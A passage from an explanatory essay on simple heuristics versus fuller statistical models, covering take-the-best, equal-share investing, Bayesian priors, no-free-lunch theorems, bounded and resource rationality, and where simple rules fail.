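$$\text{line: } -0.5y_1 + 0.5y_3 + y_4, \qquad \text{curve: } -y_1 + 4y_2 - 6y_3 + 4y_4.$$

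An error of 1 cm in week 3 moves the line's prediction by half a centimetre and the curve's by 6 cm.

Statisticians split a method's average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

If the tenant could measure the same four weeks many times over, each set of measurements would give a slightly different prediction. *Bias* is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and *variance* measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. The line ignores the slowdown, so its bias is 2 cm, but its variance is only 1.5, and its squared bias plus variance is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. The curve has no bias, but its variance is 1 + 16 + 36 + 16 = 69.

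More data would reduce the variance but not the bias. If the tenant averaged the readings from 17 identical lawns, the curve's error would be slightly smaller than the line's, at 4.06 compared with 4.09. The line's advantage is also much smaller between the readings than beyond them. With one lawn, the error for a height halfway between weeks 2 and 3 is 0.50 for the line and 0.64 for the curve.

### Take the best

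The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule that ignores most of the available information. *Take the best* chooses which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no cues, and ranks them by validity, the share of correct answers that a cue gives when it favours one option. If having a top football club distinguishes the cities in 50 pairs and points to the larger one in 40 of them, its validity is 0.8. The rule has three steps:

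1. Look up the most valid cue that remains.
2. If it favours one option, stop. If it doesn't, go back to step 1.
3. Choose the option that the cue favours, or toss a coin if every cue has failed to separate the two.

Suppose neither city is the capital, and only the first has a top football club. The rule picks the first city, even if the second has a university, an airport and a cathedral.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for the overlap between cues. *Tallying* gives every cue the same weight and counts how many favour each option. *Minimalist* works like take the best but looks up the cues in random order. The 20 data sets ranged from house prices to the sleep of mammals, and had from 3 cues for the fertility of fish to 18 for school dropout rates. The researchers fitted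 each method to half of the objects in a data set and tested its predictions on the other half.

| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old data best but lost nine percentage points on new data, while take the best lost four. Minimalist also uses few cues but did poorly, which shows that the order of the cues matters.

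Take-the-best can match a method that uses every cue when the cues differ greatly in importance. If the correct weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so the two methods always agree. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, and take-the-best sometimes gives the wrong answer. Tallying works best when the weights are nearly equal.

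The contest is limited evidence for simple rules. The organisers reduced each numerical cue to "high" or "low", which removed information that regression could have used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality adds that the early contests left out standard machine-learning methods, which did as well as take the best when Nick Chater and colleagues tried them. The entry also points out that take the best needs a ranking of the cues before it starts. Ranking ten cues from records of 22 houses means checking 231 pairs of houses on each cue. That is 2,310 checks to prepare for choices that each use two or three.

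### Equal shares

Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. Under the standard theory of investment, they decide how much to put into each asset based on the assets' average returns and how those returns vary together. For 25 assets, that means estimating 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances. The simple alternative is to divide the money equally, which requires no estimates.

In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal shares with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of financial data. None of the 14 was consistently better. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. No market is likely to stay the same for that long.

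But someone still has to choose what goes on the list, and the rule works well only if the list is sensible. An investor who splits money equally among ten technology funds and one bond fund will put 91% of it into technology.

### Are simple rules just strong assumptions?

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, concluded from such results that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort. This seems to conflict with I. J. Good's theorem that a Bayesian deciding alone can never expect to lose by looking at free information.

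The conflict disappears if regression lost because it used the information badly. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that it did, since ordinary regression has in effect no prior and trusts a small sample too much. They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights *w* for the cues *x* to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \theta \sum_j w_j^2.$$

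Here *y* is the outcome, and θ sets the strength of a prior that favours small weights. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues assume that the direction of each cue is known in advance, for example that a higher league position never makes a team less likely to win. They prove that as the prior gets stronger, the weights all shrink towards zero and the ratios between them approach one. A comparison between two options depends only on the relative weights, so an infinitely strong prior gives the same answers as tallying. They obtain take-the-best in the same way from a different prior, which plays down the overlap between cues.

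Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of every strength on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. In every data set, an intermediate prior beat both ordinary regression and the simple rule. When the directions were known, regression even beat tallying, which suggests that some of tallying's earlier success came from regression's errors about the directions. The researchers took those directions from the full data, including the cases used for testing, which no real agent could do. But their other model learned the directions from the training data alone, and an intermediate prior again performed best in every data set.

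The lawn shows why. Suppose the tenant gives the curve's prediction a weight of λ and the line's a weight of 1 − λ. The average squared error is then

$$4(1-\lambda)^2 + 1.5 + 67.5\lambda^2.$$

The error is lowest, at 5.3, when λ is about 0.06, which is a little better than the line's 5.5. Some mixture will always beat the line unless the line has no bias, but the tenant must know the bias and the noise to find the best one. Any λ above 0.11 is worse than the line alone, and an even split raises the error to 19.4.

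The best reply open to defenders of heuristics is that an agent can also choose the wrong prior. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, complain that Bayesian models often make assumptions for mathematical convenience that need not hold in nature. Defenders of heuristics have also made more modest claims than the one about thinking that takes no time or effort. Collins quotes them in *The power of heuristics* as accepting that only some simple rules will do well in any given environment.

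Parpart and colleagues make the stronger case that discarding information is never ideal. But a real agent may still have reason to do it. They acknowledge that the intermediate methods may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case the simple rules could be an efficient substitute.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Neither simple rules nor fuller models can predict best in every situation. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a group of results known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Roughly, if we average over all possible worlds and count them equally, every method of prediction does equally well on cases it has not seen.

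Suppose an agent has a long record of yes-or-no outcomes and has to predict the next three. Those three could turn out in eight ways. If the agent predicts "yes" each time, it gets three right in one case, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one, for an average of 1.5. Any other set of predictions has the same average, whatever the record contains. Averaged over all eight cases, the take-the-best heuristic is therefore no better than a rule that always makes the opposite choice.

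The theorems show that no method can outperform another without some assumption about the world, which is Hume's point in mathematical form, but they do not show that all methods are equally good in the world we live in. Counting all worlds equally is itself a strong assumption, because it means that the past carries no information about the future. It also gives almost all the weight to worlds without patterns. For example, fewer than one in 500 trillion 100-bit sequences can be described in 50 bits or fewer.

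Under the theorems, simple and complex rules also have the same average performance, so the case for either has to come from facts about the environment.

### Three standards for a rule

Even in a known environment, people disagree about what makes a rule good. Suppose a student has one minute for 15 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Working out an answer takes 10 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. Picking the longest option takes one second and succeeds 80% of the time, because this examiner writes the correct answers more carefully than the wrong ones.

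A rule is *ecologically rational* to the extent that it succeeds in its environment. Picking the longest option is ecologically rational with this examiner, but it would succeed only a quarter of the time with one who varied the lengths at random. Hertwig and colleagues list features that determine whether simple rules succeed, including how predictable the outcome is, how much data there is and how far the cues overlap. This standard explains why a rule works, but a rule can do well even when the agent could easily have used a better one.

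*Bounded optimality*, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in 1995, requires the best program for a given machine and environment:

$$p^* = \underset{p \,\in\, \text{programs for } M}{\arg\max}\; V(p, M, E),$$

where *V* is how well program *p* does, on average, when machine *M* runs it in environment *E*. It applies to the whole program instead of to each decision. The student's best plan is to work out five answers and pick the longest option for the other ten, which takes exactly 60 seconds and earns 12.5 points on average. Picking the longest option every time earns 12. Working everything out earns 5.4, because there is time for only six questions.

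Finding the best program is usually very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, however complex the problems become.

*Resource rationality* subtracts the cost of thinking from its benefit. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defined it in 2020 as using the heuristic *h* that achieves

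$$\max_h \; \big\{\, \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h] \,\big\}$$

among those the agent's brain can carry out. Working out an answer gains the student 0.1 points for nine extra seconds, so it is worthwhile if a second costs less than about 0.011 points. This calculation is easier than finding the best program for the whole exam, but it needs a price for a second, and the correct price depends on what else the student could do with the time.

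### Does choosing how to think lead to a regress?

Deciding which rule to use also takes time. If the student spends two seconds deciding for each question, half the minute is gone. The remaining 30 seconds are enough to work out one answer and pick the longest option for the rest, which earns 12.1 points, hardly more than picking the longest option without deliberating. Deciding whether to deliberate would take time too, and so on. This generalizes Savage's worry about the effort of computing a digit of π.

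One reply is that the agent need not do the optimising itself, because evolution, a designer or a teacher may have selected its program. A bounded-optimal program is the best one for its machine even if it never evaluates an alternative. If a teacher has advised the student to work out five answers and guess the rest, the student can follow that advice without using any of the minute to choose a strategy. This reply stops the regress for someone judging the student from outside, but it doesn't help a student whom nobody has advised.

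After several practice exams, such a student can easily tell which plan has earned the most points, and choosing it again takes almost no time. Defenders of heuristics add that choosing a rule is often easier than it looks, because many rules fit only one type of task or need information the agent lacks. For example, someone who has heard of neither city cannot use the rule of choosing the one they recognise.

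These replies show that an agent can stop deliberating at a sensible point, but not that it will. An agent can learn which rule works best only if it faces the task repeatedly, and it may keep using a rule out of habit after the conditions that made the rule good have changed.

### Can resource rationality fit any behaviour?

Psychologists also use resource rationality to explain what people do, and critics object that it can explain anything. If people perform badly at some task, a researcher can always suppose that doing better would have taken more effort than it was worth.

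In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) replies that assuming optimality is useful because people depart from it in informative ways. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to the discovery of Neptune. By assuming that Newton's law was exact, astronomers found that Uranus was slightly off its predicted path, which led them to Neptune in 1846.

Fleig-Goldstein's main example is how people sort things into categories. An ideal learner would consider every way of grouping the objects seen so far. But ten objects can form 115,975 different groupings, and twenty can form 52 trillion. Adam Sanborn and colleagues modelled a learner that keeps only a few possible groupings, chosen at random according to their probabilities. With 100 groupings, the model comes close to the ideal. With just one, it best matches people, including two of their departures from the ideal:

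- The order in which people see the examples affects their answers.
- If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, about 10% of people choose it, although an ideal learner would always choose the most probable one.

Thomas Icard then found in simulations that if thinking took no effort, a learner that kept ten groupings would do better than one that kept a single grouping. Keeping a second grouping improved the results by only 1–2% of the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong prediction. So if people make the best use of their resources, the effort of keeping a second grouping must outweigh that gain.

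On its own, this inference is open to the critics' objection, because Icard inferred the cost by assuming people are optimal. The cost can be tested only if it predicts something else, such as how many groupings people keep in a different task. Fleig-Goldstein requires this step to rule out costs invented to fit one result, but leaves it to future research.

Work on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number, is more advanced. Lieder and colleagues explain it by supposing that people stop adjusting their estimate when further adjustment is no longer worth the time. Their model also reproduces the more puzzling finding that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they came up with the starting number themselves but not when the experimenter supplied it.

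A companion paper, *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026), accepts that the assumption of resource rationality is unfalsifiable. It defines a constraint as anything psychological that worsens performance at a task, so by definition every agent does as well as its constraints allow. Researchers can still test which constraints a person has.

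Suppose one hypothesis is that people have limited memory, and a second is that they also need time or effort to take samples. If only memory is limited, no result will ever refute the second hypothesis, because the effect of the added constraint might still appear in some harder task. But if both constraints are real, some result will eventually refute the first hypothesis. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that researchers should begin with the fewest constraints and add one only when the data require it. If the possible sets of constraints can be put in a suitable order, this method eventually reaches the true set and keeps it.

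The guarantee applies only in the long run, and it assumes that the data will eventually reveal each constraint. But *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* stresses that a single departure from the ideal usually has many possible causes. Fleig-Goldstein responds by identifying a constraint by the conditions in which performance fails, such as when someone can recall a list of seven items but not eight, and leaving the mechanism open.

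This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it means resource rationality can no longer serve as a standard for judging people. Fleig-Goldstein's list of constraints includes taking too few samples for the resources available. An agent that wastes its resources is therefore still "resource-rational", because its wastefulness counts as one of its constraints. Criticising a way of thinking requires a narrower definition, under which some failures count as mistakes.

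### When simple rules fail

A rule that fits one environment can fail when the environment changes. If a new examiner writes long wrong answers, the student's rule will do worse than guessing. Some simple rules are less vulnerable to change than the fuller methods they replace. Equal shares, for instance, uses no estimates from past returns, so it has none that can become outdated. Tallying still works when the importance of each cue changes, provided the cues still point the same way. Knowing why its rule works protects an agent best, because the agent can then tell when a change, such as somebody moving the barometer's needle, makes the rule useless.

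*Rare, harmful events* are hard to learn about from experience because a short record usually doesn't contain them. Suppose a risky option pays 10 on 99% of occasions and loses 2,000 on the rest, while a safe one always pays 5. The risky option loses 10.1 on average. An agent that tries both 20 times, then chooses whichever has done better, has an 82% chance of seeing no loss and picking the risky one. Regression on the same 20 results would not help, because they don't include a loss. The agent needs knowledge from another source, such as an understanding that a badly ventilated heater can produce carbon monoxide, to avoid the danger without first experiencing it.

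Every mistake counts equally in the contests between heuristics and regression, so the results provide little evidence about this danger. A rule that is right 71% of the time could be wrong in the cases that matter most.

Opponents can learn a rule and exploit it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that simple rules succeed mostly where nothing is competing with the agent, and that catching a liar is a different problem from catching a ball. Hertwig and colleagues reply that simple rules may be especially useful against opponents, because opponents are so hard to predict. The usual solution in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An agent's equilibrium strategy is sure to be its best choice only if the others play theirs, and many games have several equilibria.

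A penalty kick shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a kicker who aims right scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper dives left and 60% if the goalkeeper dives right. A kicker who aims left scores 40% and 80% of the time against the same dives. Hertwig and colleagues discuss a simple rule: choose the action with the best average result across the opponent's possible actions. Under this rule, the kicker always aims right. The equilibrium strategy is to choose randomly, aiming right with probability 4/7.

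| Kicker's strategy | Goalkeeper dives at random | Goalkeeper always dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Always aim right | 75% | 60% |
| Aim right four times in seven | 69% | 69% |

The simple rule does better than a fuller model against a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the kicker, but worse against one who has watched a few earlier kicks. The second case matters less for an agent that meets each opponent only once and whose habits nobody records.

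The last danger is a possibility the agent has not thought of. Fuller models share this weakness, but some simple rules can handle it better than others. The take-the-best rule always picks one of the options it is given, so someone who used it to choose between two poisonous mushrooms would eat one of them. A rule with a fixed standard can reject both. Someone who eats only mushrooms they recognise as safe is protected even against poisons they have never heard of, but will also pass up many good mushrooms.
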